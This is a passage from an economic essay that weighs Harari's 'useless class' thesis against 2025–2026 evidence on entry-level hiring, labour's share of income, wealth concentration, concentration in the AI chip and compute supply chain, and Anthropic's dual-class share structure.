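Several other explanations seem insufficient. The gap remained when the researchers left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they controlled for remote work and exposure to higher interest rates. It also kept widening well after interest rates peaked. Their earlier note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), argues that interest rates affect employment in general but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so disproportionately.

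Still, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they can't determine how much of the gap AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. When they allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring, the estimates point the same way but depend more on the exact method. This is a weakness because a firm cutting back for other reasons might also employ many young people in exposed jobs.

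Another limitation is that an exposure score describes an occupation and doesn't show which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found this out for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. With the national statistics office, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in 11 exposed occupations including software development, accounting, journalism and teaching. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. Their difference-in-differences method compares how outcomes changed for people or workplaces that adopted chatbots with how they changed for those that didn't, which removes any constant difference between the two groups.

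The study found no effect of chatbots on average earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. The result held even for people who used chatbots every day and said they saved a lot of time.

Denmark had the same decline in early-career jobs as the United States in several exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had no larger decline than the others. Humlum and Vestergaard work out the most that adoption could explain. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots. If the share of early-career workers at each of them had fallen by a third of a percentage point, the largest drop the estimates allow, the overall share would have fallen by

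0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points

The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so chatbot adoption explains less than a quarter of it and possibly none.

The Danish data also show signs of reinstatement. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking their output or writing rules for their use. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other work. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other employed people's. I am wary of crediting the chatbots with all of that, since people often change occupation for better pay.

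The Danish figures stop in December 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions, so they can't show what effect agents have had since. The American gap has widened since then. About 40% of workers at Danish workplaces with no chatbot initiative had used chatbots on the job anyway, which makes the comparison between adopters and non-adopters less clear. Employers might also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work later. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such hiring freezes as a possible cause of the decline, and comparing adopters with non-adopters would not detect them.

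In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, which estimates how many American white-collar jobs are missing. Irwin and Brown report that the country would now have about 33.4 million such jobs if white-collar employment had continued along its 2005–2019 path. It has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or roughly 4.5%. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

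Boak (2026) reported in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US has more than $500 million to help workers adapt to AI, and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. Its researchers attribute only part of the shortfall in office work to AI, and also cite higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The estimate depends on the assumption that office work would otherwise have kept growing at its old rate, which nobody can check.

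Their figures on job advertisements are more closely tied to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. Even this gap could partly reflect the boom, which is included in that average. McKinsey Quarterly cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work, which makes novices harder to train.

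### Unemployed or unemployable?

Harari wrote that the useless class "will not merely be unemployed — it will be unemployable". Someone unemployable in his sense could not earn a living in any occupation, even after retraining. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That would be a severe recession, but at least four in five people in the labour force would still have work, and many of the others might find it again.

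The studies of hiring don't measure whether people are unemployable, because a young person whom no software company will hire may be working somewhere else. Since April 2023, white-collar employment in the United States has fallen by about 700,000, but the total number of jobs has grown by 3.7 million. To test Harari's claim, researchers would have to follow people for years after they lost a job or failed to get a first one, and see whether they ever found work that paid enough to live on.

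In McKinsey's forecast, Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million American workers in declining occupations (the range is 6 to 16 million) may need to change jobs over the next decade. Only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate, and most of the declining jobs are badly paid, so many of the people who need retraining will have little money for it. This supports Harari's worry about the cashier and the insurance agent. But Ramírez and colleagues also find that every one of these workers has some route into growing work, and governments can change licence requirements.

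In American payroll data, the workers falling behind so far are in their early twenties, whereas Harari worried about middle-aged workers who could not learn a new trade. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that this is because AI is good at codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer. Older workers also have tacit knowledge, learned through practice and from coworkers. In occupations that rely on it, employment of experienced workers has risen.

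That could lead to something like Harari's outcome in a different way. If employers stop hiring beginners, fewer people will gain the experience that now protects older workers, and AI may meanwhile learn more of what those workers know. Firms that will need experienced staff in ten years have a reason to train some now, but each would rather hire people a competitor trained. The data cover less than four years, and for most of that time AI was much weaker than the agents that can now do a day's programming. They are good evidence that mass displacement has not happened yet, but only weak evidence about employment in 2050.

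Governments could also decide to keep people in work. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, proposes using revenue from AI-driven productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. Sperling argues that a tight job market lets workers demand better wages and conditions. The new carers and teachers would do useful work. But if taxes on AI paid their wages, they would depend on the government's willingness to keep collecting and spending the money, and a strike would not stop the machines that produced it.

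## If machines do more of the work, who receives the income?

Harari expects the owners of AI to collect most of what workers lose. But machines have taken over work for two centuries, and for most of that time workers kept a fairly steady share of income. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, as *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel, notes.

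Workers kept their share of income because additional machines usually made their labor more valuable. A carpenter has only two hands, so a third hammer adds little until the workshop hires a second carpenter. As the number of hammers grows, each one earns its owner less and carpenters' pay rises. Machines that need no operator can reverse this.

### How easily machines replace people

Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how strongly firms switch between labour and capital when the relative cost changes:

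σ = (% change in K/L) / (% change in w/r)

K is the amount of capital firms use, L the amount of labour, w the wage, and r the yearly cost of using one unit of capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. If they use 20% more, σ is 2.

Now suppose the economy acquires 10% more machines per worker. When σ is 2, the return on each machine falls by only about 5% relative to wages, so the owners' share of income rises. When σ is 0.5, the return falls by about 20%, and the owners' share shrinks even though they own more machines. In a competitive economy with a constant σ, the general rule is

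capital share / labour share = [a / (1 − a)] × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where a, a number between 0 and 1, represents how heavily the current technology relies on capital. If σ is above one, the exponent is positive and more capital per worker raises the capital share. If σ is below one, the exponent is negative and more capital lowers it. Take an economy with a capital share of 40% and let capital per worker quadruple. The capital share rises to 57% if σ is 2 and falls to 14% if σ is 0.5.

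When σ is exactly one, capital's and labour's shares of income stay constant. Early growth models used this special case, the Cobb–Douglas function. *AI and jobs* explains that this choice ruled out from the start the possibility of technology benefiting capital at labour's expense.

Most evidence puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which consistently found that capital does not easily replace labour in the American economy. If so, adding machines should have raised labour's share of income, but that share has fallen in the United States since about 2000.

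Part of the explanation may be that automation also changes a. When software takes over a task, capital performs more of the tasks even if capital per worker stays the same. In the example above, if we choose units so that K/L starts at 1, raising a from 0.4 to 0.5 lifts the capital share to 50% whatever σ is. New tasks for people lower a again. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the simulated labour share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new human tasks and about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. So a low σ doesn't guarantee that workers will keep their share.

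But wages can rise even when labour's share of income falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models both effects. More AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI is above one, but it lowers wages only when the elasticity is above about three. Between those values, workers earn more, but the owners of AI gain faster. Harari's useless class would require an elasticity of roughly three or more, but inequality could grow a great deal at lower values.

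### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy, output is 100 and the labour share is 60%. The bottom 90% of people earn 70% of all labour income and own 20% of the capital. They receive 42 from work and 8 from assets, or 50 in total. AI then doubles output and cuts the labour share to 20%. The table compares this with two less favourable outcomes.

| | Output | Labour share | Bottom 90%: from work | Bottom 90%: from assets | Bottom 90%: total | Their share of income |
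|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 42 | 8 | 50 | 50% |
| Output doubles | 200 | 20% | 28 | 32 | 60 | 30% |
| Output doubles, labour share falls further | 200 | 10% | 14 | 36 | 50 | 25% |
| No growth | 100 | 20% | 14 | 16 | 30 | 30% |

If output doubles and the labour share is 20%, the income of the bottom 90% rises from 50 to 60, while that of the top tenth rises from 50 to 140. An optimist could cite the gain for most people, and a pessimist could cite the wider gap. With output doubled, the bottom 90% would end up with less than they have now only if the labour share fell below 10%. Without growth, a labour share of 20% would leave them with 30, so a technology that replaces workers without producing much more would be far worse for them.

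The total of 60 also doesn't show the large differences within the bottom 90%. Their income from work falls by a third, and only their income from assets makes up for it, so someone who owns nothing has no way to offset the loss. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

The assumption about ownership is generous too. Much of the new income would probably go to shareholders, and according to Trammell and Patel, the wealthiest 10% of American households own 93% of publicly traded shares. If the bottom 90% still receive a fifth of the original 40 in capital income but only 7% of the additional 120, they get 28 + 8 + 8.4 = 44.4, less than they had before AI.

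The example leaves out taxes and prices. Taxing away 40 of the top tenth's 140 and giving it to everyone else would restore the old 50% share. AI may also make services cheaper without lowering the price of food or housing, which would affect households differently depending on what they buy.

### The case for extreme concentration

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate from one generation to the next unless wars, taxes or reckless heirs intervene. The rich save more of their income, and they earn higher returns because they can hire better managers and buy into investments closed to other people. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a growing stock of capital raised wages and lowered the return on capital, which limited inequality. They expect his argument to hold in the future,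 because under full automation a growing stock of capital would no longer have these effects.

Trammell and Patel define full automation as a state in which capital is abundant and machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would no longer depend on them, and the share of income going to owners of capital would approach 100%. Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone's wealth consisted of the same mixture of assets, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

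Trammell and Patel expect inequality to rise further, because poorer people tend to own assets that would gain less from AI. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or running robots. Shares in companies should do much better, but their ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient that Trammell and Patel calculate to be above 0.9. Start-ups built around AI might do better still, but most people can't invest in private companies. The fraction of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% by the time they wrote.

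Small differences in how fast owners' fortunes grow would then compound. If one family's fortune grows by 6% a year after spending and another's by 4%, the ratio between them doubles about every 36 years. At present, new entrepreneurs become rich and reduce the share of wealth held by old fortunes. Trammell and Patel argue that once AI can found and run companies, the entrepreneur is itself capital that somebody owns and can leave to an heir.

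Their forecast is conditional on governments not redistributing heavily, and it sets no date for full automation. They cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that gave a median date just after 2100, but the researchers replied in 2023, when AI was much less capable.

The elite in this forecast also differs from Harari's. He wrote about the people who own the algorithms. Trammell and Patel's winners are those who start out richest, save the most and take the right amount of risk, and they could own robot factories or power stations instead of algorithms.

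### Human services, wider ownership and competition

Even a very productive machine can increase the labour share if people still want things that only humans can provide. Suppose AI makes manufactured goods and software almost free, but sick people still want human nurses. Households have no use for ten times as many gadgets, so they spend what they save on nursing. The supply of nurses can't grow as fast as that of gadgets, so nurses' pay rises. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Trammell and Patel accept that it would protect workers as long as some important service depended on them.

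They answer that the machine version can be worse than a human, as long as it is good enough that people don't move their spending to the human version as everything else gets cheaper. Rising wages also push people towards the machine version, because they make human work more expensive. If output grew tenfold while the number of workers and the labour share stayed the same, average pay would grow tenfold too. A patient who would choose a human nurse at today's price might then settle for a robot that costs a tenth as much as the nurse.

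It is hard to know whether people would choose a human nurse over a competent robot, because nobody has yet had to make that choice. Spectators have stayed loyal to human chess players, which is encouraging, but they give up very little by doing so. To preserve labour's share of income, people would have to keep spending more than half of a rapidly growing income on each other's work.

Wider ownership could help even if labour became worth very little. The fraction of Americans who own no shares has been falling, though it was still 42% in 2022. People who can't invest in start-ups directly can still own a small part of one through a public company such as Microsoft, which holds a stake in OpenAI. Trammell and Patel add that AI might make it cheaper to pool small savings and to judge what a private company is worth. But a few shares don't provide enough to live on, and the poorer half of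 American households together hold only 1% of public shares. In the worked example, if labour's share of income were 20%, the bottom 90% would need 45% of all capital, more than twice what they have, to keep half of total income.

Competition could keep AI companies from making exceptional profits. Most of the gains from railways went to people who sent or bought goods by rail rather than to the railway companies. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said at Yale in November that AI might likewise become "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity". He also described an outcome in which a few companies win and their owners take most of the gains.

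Barr had explained why the second outcome is plausible in a July speech titled *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. Drawing on a 2025 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, he said that large companies have an advantage because AI needs so much data and computing power, and that a company with a strong model can use it to develop the next one.

Competition is a good answer to the fear that a handful of AI developers will own everything, but a weaker one to the fear that income will shift to owners of capital in general, because the formula for the capital share already assumes perfect competition. Rivalry between AI companies lowers the price of using a model, which benefits their customers, but it doesn't restore the bargaining position of workers whom a cheap machine could replace. Even if profits on models disappeared, the owners of land, energy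 and data centres could still collect a large share of income. Barr himself said that competition alone would not reduce inequality.

### More equal wages, less equal wealth

Well before full automation, AI could make wages more equal but wealth less equal. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), combines data on individual households with a model in which firms choose which tasks to automate. Earlier automation increased both wage and wealth inequality. AI can do some of the work of highly paid people, so it could bring their wages closer to everyone else's.

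Rockall and colleagues identify two things that might offset this for high earners. Their work tends to combine well with AI, which could make them more productive. They also own more assets, so they benefit when the return on capital rises. A lawyer whose fees fell might recover the loss through a share portfolio, which a cleaner is much less likely to have.

The effect on wealth is particularly large when firms decide how much AI to adopt. A company saves far more by automating an hour of work that costs $200 than one that costs $20, so the chance to replace expensive staff leads it to adopt more AI. The savings go to its owners. Anyone who measured only wages would therefore miss much of the effect, and might even conclude that society was becoming more equal.

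The forecast for wages depends on whether AI replaces skilled workers or helps them. Barr cites a Federal Reserve survey in which 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, against 10% of those with no more than a high school education. Less educated workers are safer if AI mostly replaces the people who use it, but they fall behind if it mostly makes those users more productive. The forecast for wealth is more certain, since high earners already own most of the assets.

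### The American labour share and top fortunes in 2026

The American labour share is at a record low. Reuters reports that it stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). The quarterly index in the Bureau's *Nonfarm Business Sector* fell another 0.7% in the third quarter, which would put the share at about 52.4%.

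Another measure, from the Commerce Department, compares employees' pay and benefits with all income in the economy, so the workers' share excludes what self-employed people earn from their work. By this measure, workers received 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) notes that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half. Corporate profits reached a record share in the same quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

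Most of the decline in labour's share of income happened before AI could have caused it. Haver Analytics, a data company, calculates the share after excluding taxes on production and imports from income. By this measure, it fell from 69% to 61% between 2000 and 2022. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. In a commentary with data up to the first quarter of 2026, Haver says a further decline driven by AI "hasn't happened yet".

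Since then the official index has fallen by nearly 2% in two quarters, after barely moving in the previous two. The details for the second quarter point to inflation rather than AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of only 1.4%. Hourly pay rose by 2.7%, much less than consumer prices, so its purchasing power fell at a rate of 3.1%. If machines were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should have grown much faster. The labour share could recover if pay catches up with prices.

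The labour share also leaves out rising asset prices, one of the main ways AI makes people rich. National income doesn't include these increases, so the founders of an AI company can become billionaires before it earns any profit, without changing the labour share. Their gains appear in wealth figures instead. The top 1% held 31.7% of net worth in the third quarter of 2025, up from 30.8% a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. Barr says the bottom half of households hold less than 3%.

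The richest 0.1% had a net worth of $25.1 trillion in the first quarter of 2026, nearly half of the $55.0 trillion held by the top 1% as a whole, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 0.1%* and *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. The net worth of the richest 0.1% had grown by about 12% in a year.

These figures are consistent with Harari's prediction, but they would look similar in any stock market boom. The top 1% own 54% of public shares, so their part of total wealth tends to rise and fall with share prices. An AI company's price also depends on the profits investors expect it to make years from now. If competition keeps those profits low, some of this wealth will disappear.

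## Is control of AI itself becoming more concentrated?

Harari claimed in 2018 that data are the crucial asset. If he was right, power over AI should go to whoever holds the most data. He thought that Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent were ahead in the race to collect data, and that the information they gathered was worth more than all the advertising they sold. Machine learning improves with more data, so a database covering a billion people should produce better algorithms than one covering a million.

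Yet two of the three developers that used the most compute at the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, started without a search engine or social network to draw on. They trained their early models mostly on text that anyone could find online. Data still matter, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Good public text is running out, and 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Both help companies with their own stores of emails, searches and videos. But developers increasingly let models generate training data or practise in simulations, which in effect replaces data with compute, while it is much harder to make up for a lack of chips with more data.

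Skilled researchers are scarce too, but they tend to go where the compute is, because they need it. They can also leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Harari did pick some of the right companies, since Google and Facebook's parent, Meta, are now among the largest owners of AI chips. Their advertising income has probably helped them more than the data, which he thought was more valuable, because the income pays for chips.

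### The supply chain, layer by layer

The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures each layer of the industry with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use:

index = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Each s is one firm's market share, as a fraction. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% score 3,800, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, a rough count of serious competitors.

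| Layer | Largest suppliers | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, by use | Largest firm 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Top three 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | Top three 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| AI chips | Nvidia 86% | at least 7,400 | at most 1.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
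| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML 100% | 10,000 | 1 |

Control is much more concentrated towards the physical end of the chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Factories in Taiwan produce 92% of the most advanced processors, and Taiwan's TSMC does nearly all the packaging, which joins processors and memory into a working AI chip. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal that chips need in tiny amounts.

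China's monopoly on gallium gives it more power through restricting supply than through raising prices. If an input makes up 1% of a product's cost, doubling the input's price raises that cost by only about 1%, but a manufacturer that can't get the input can't make the product. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

Several firms and governments can each stop part of the supply chain, but none owns all of it, so these monopolies don't form the small elite Harari describes. ASML can hold up everyone who makes advanced chips, but it has no major AI business of its own and would lose its income if it stopped selling. The companies are also based in different countries, whose governments can block exports.

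The 86% figure for AI chips probably excludes the chips Google designs for its own data centres, which account for roughly a fifth of the world's AI compute. Google can therefore partly avoid Nvidia's prices, but it still needs other companies to manufacture and package its designs.

The figure for models probably makes that layer look more competitive than it is. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models, so its customers are people who like to compare models. It excludes everyone who uses ChatGPT directly, and OpenAI has about a billion users. Akimitsu warns that the figure is a snapshot of one platform.

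Applications, such as a program that drafts contracts, are the easiest layer to enter, because a start-up can rent a model instead of training one. But the company that supplies the model may then launch a rival product. Korinek and Vipra worry about such vertical integration, in which one company controls several layers and can favour its own products.

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds that most of the benefit of competition comes from the first few rivals. It uses a textbook model in which the market power of m equal firms is 1/m. Going from one firm to four cuts market power from 1 to 0.25, while going from ten to twenty-five cuts it only from 0.10 to 0.04. By this reasoning, the market for AI models could lose several developers without much harm to customers, but a merger between the last two or three would do serious harm.

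### Who owns the compute?

The research group Epoch AI estimates who owns the world's AI computing power, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used chip. By that measure, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63% of the total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone has about a quarter, the equivalent of 5 million H100s. Ownership of computing power became more concentrated while more companies learned to build good models.

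Frontier AI models are often trained on chips that other companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, with Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI behind them. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have been first. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. Together, the five labs probably used less than half the world's AI compute, though Epoch AI expects their share to grow.

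Renting compute can make an AI developer dependent on its competitors. Anthropic gets compute from Google and SpaceXAI, both of which sell rival models. Either supplier could raise its prices or give its own researchers priority when chips are short. So far, suppliers also compete with one another for business, which gives a large customer some protection.

The gap between the United States and China is much wider. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share was falling. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and the capacity Chinese companies rent abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap.

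Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, illustrates the difference. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026, about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. By Epoch AI's count, a Google site already had 80,000 in August 2024, so Horinger is two years behind on this measure. Horinger also needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent, while OpenAI's fleet needed about 1.1. China can partly make up for inefficient chips with more electricity. American companies are often short of electricity instead, because a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

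Electricity won't help much if there are too few chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory to fall from 73 times Huawei's in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine. Nvidia's lead in total computing power would therefore shrink only from about 200-fold to about 100-fold.

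The American government could narrow the gap much faster by allowing chip exports to China. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. China's position therefore depends partly on decisions in Washington, the kind of dependence Harari fears for weaker countries.

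China looks much stronger when measured by models instead of compute. Akimitsu reports that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Epoch AI's 2025 data, and American ones 68. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter. Release counts give minor and major models equal weight, and OpenRouter's users are not typical. Still, with a twentieth of the world's AI compute, China can evidently make models that many developers want to use.

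### Will a few developers pull ahead?

Frontier models are expensive to train but fairly cheap to run. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million and that spending on frontier training had been tripling every year. At that rate, a training run would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026.

Such costs favour large companies. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to train and $20 a year per customer to serve. To break even in a year, a developer with 400 million customers has to charge each of them $30, including $10 for training, while a developer with 40 million has to charge $120, including $100 for training. One model can also serve doctors, lawyers and programmers, which makes it easier for a large developer to spread the cost.

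If two developers in this example compete on price until both charge about $20, customers get a very good deal but neither company recovers its training costs. Korinek and Vipra thought the real market was close to this in late 2024, when prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Such fierce competition may last only as long as investors are willing to fund the losses, and today's low prices could eventually lead to fewer companies.

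Some developers now cover more than their running costs. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 11% for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. But the company's stock market filing also disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, and Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by the five big American companies that own the chips would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Very few newcomers could spend on that scale.

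Feedback from users could strengthen whichever company is already ahead. More customers produce more conversations to learn from, which can improve the company's AI and attract still more customers. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which several firms can coexist while this feedback is weak, but above a certain strength the market tips towards one company, even if that company does nothing unfair. The threshold depends on how much the feedback improves the AI compared with how quickly the advantage wears off. OpenAI's experience suggests that the market has not crossed this threshold. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's models, sold directly and through Microsoft, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, yet competitors matched their quality within a year.

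If AI speeds up AI research, the leading developer might be harder to catch. Suppose some measure of ability doubles every year. A developer with a six-month lead then has about 1.4 times its rival's ability. If automated research makes ability double every three months, the same lead means four times the ability. An open-weight model "some months behind" could then be much less useful than it is now. In Mowshowitz's reading of the Anthropic filing, automated research is the core of the business plan, under the name "closing the loop", and the company warns that it would lose to its rivals without it.

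Automated researchers would still need chips to run experiments. This limits how fast a leading developer could accelerate, but it also means a developer with excellent ideas and few chips would struggle to keep up.

In recent years, however, imitators have followed quickly. In September 2023, GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 labs with models better than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months while improving the model.

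Imitation is easy partly because rivals can learn a good deal from a finished model. They see what is possible, and they can use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. The copy usually costs far less than the original. Developers can try to forbid or detect distillation, but a company that sells answers to the public can't easily stop customers from saving them.

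Some developers give their models away. Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because it made its money from advertising, and in 2023 it was too far behind OpenAI to compete with it in selling access. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the frontier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models and support some training. A developer can't take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded, but it can decide not to release the next one.

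Customers can also switch easily, since many programs need only small changes to use a different model. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz considers this disappointing and links it to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's. Switching may become harder as companies let one supplier's agents learn their procedures and handle their records.

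The number of good models has grown since 2023, and so has the cost of staying at the frontier. Both trends can continue for some time, with a small group of leaders and a larger group of cheaper followers. Whether the followers limit the leaders' profits depends on how much customers will pay for a model that is a few months ahead.

### Seven founders and one share

A handful of people can control even a company with millions of shareholders. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) announced it would offer 980 million shares, or about 5% of the company at that valuation.

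*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that a single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on almost everything Anthropic's shareholders decide. The share gives no right to profits and belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The public's shares carry one vote each, but together they can never carry more than 49.9% of the votes.

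The founders also each have about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Together, these shares make up roughly 9% of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave them with less than 2% of Anthropic but still most of the votes. Amazon and Google have shares that entitle them to profits but normally give them no vote. As suppliers of compute, though, they have other ways to put pressure on the company.

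The founders' power has some limits. If most of them can't agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The special share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board. Its four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. But Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

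Arrangements like this are common in technology. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. A company that might have to give up profit for safety has a reason to protect its managers from impatient shareholders, but the same protection would cover managers who made reckless decisions.

Spreading share ownership would therefore address only half the problem Harari describes. A pension fund that buys Anthropic shares gives its members part of the profits, which matters if income moves from workers to owners, but almost no influence over what the company builds or whom it supplies.

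### Making AI and using it

Optimists often point to the billion people who already use AI. Wide use can spread the benefits if the tools remain good and affordable. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) says that whether they do depends largely on whether new companies can enter the market and customers can switch at low cost. But even when many people use AI, a few companies can still produce most of it, and wide use may even increase their power. A company can do far more damage by withdrawing its models if they run hospitals, banks and schools than if its customers are a few thousand hobbyists.

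Harari's claim that the owners collect the gains depends on profits being concentrated. That could happen at any layer of the industry, but so far it looks more likely in chips than in models. His claim about dominant countries depends on something other countries can't replace, which describes advanced chips better than models. His claim about dictators depends on neither condition, because open-weight models, which weaken large AI companies, can also be downloaded by a government that wants to monitor its citizens.

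Open-weight models are the best evidence against the idea that a few companies will decide who may use AI, but they do much less to equalise how much AI each user can run. A small model works on a laptop, while a large team of agents needs a data centre. If OpenAI and Huawei ran the same downloaded model, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could support about twenty times as many copies as the whole Horinger site.

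## Do people lose political power when they are no longer needed?

Harari argues that governments began providing schools and vaccines to ordinary people in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because elites needed large numbers of healthy, educated workers and soldiers. "Governments didn't educate and vaccinate to be nice", he writes in Nation's *Is inequality about to get worse?* Today the best armies rely on a few professionals with advanced equipment, and factories increasingly run on machines. He concludes that people whom nobody needs may depend on the goodwill of a small elite, which could easily abandon them in a crisis such as a climate catastrophe.

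Harari also thinks the people in his "useless class" would find it hard to fight back. In the Atlantic essay, he wrote, "It is much harder to struggle against irrelevance than against exploitation." The people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions had no political power, but the economy could not run without them. The useless class would start with only their votes to bargain with.

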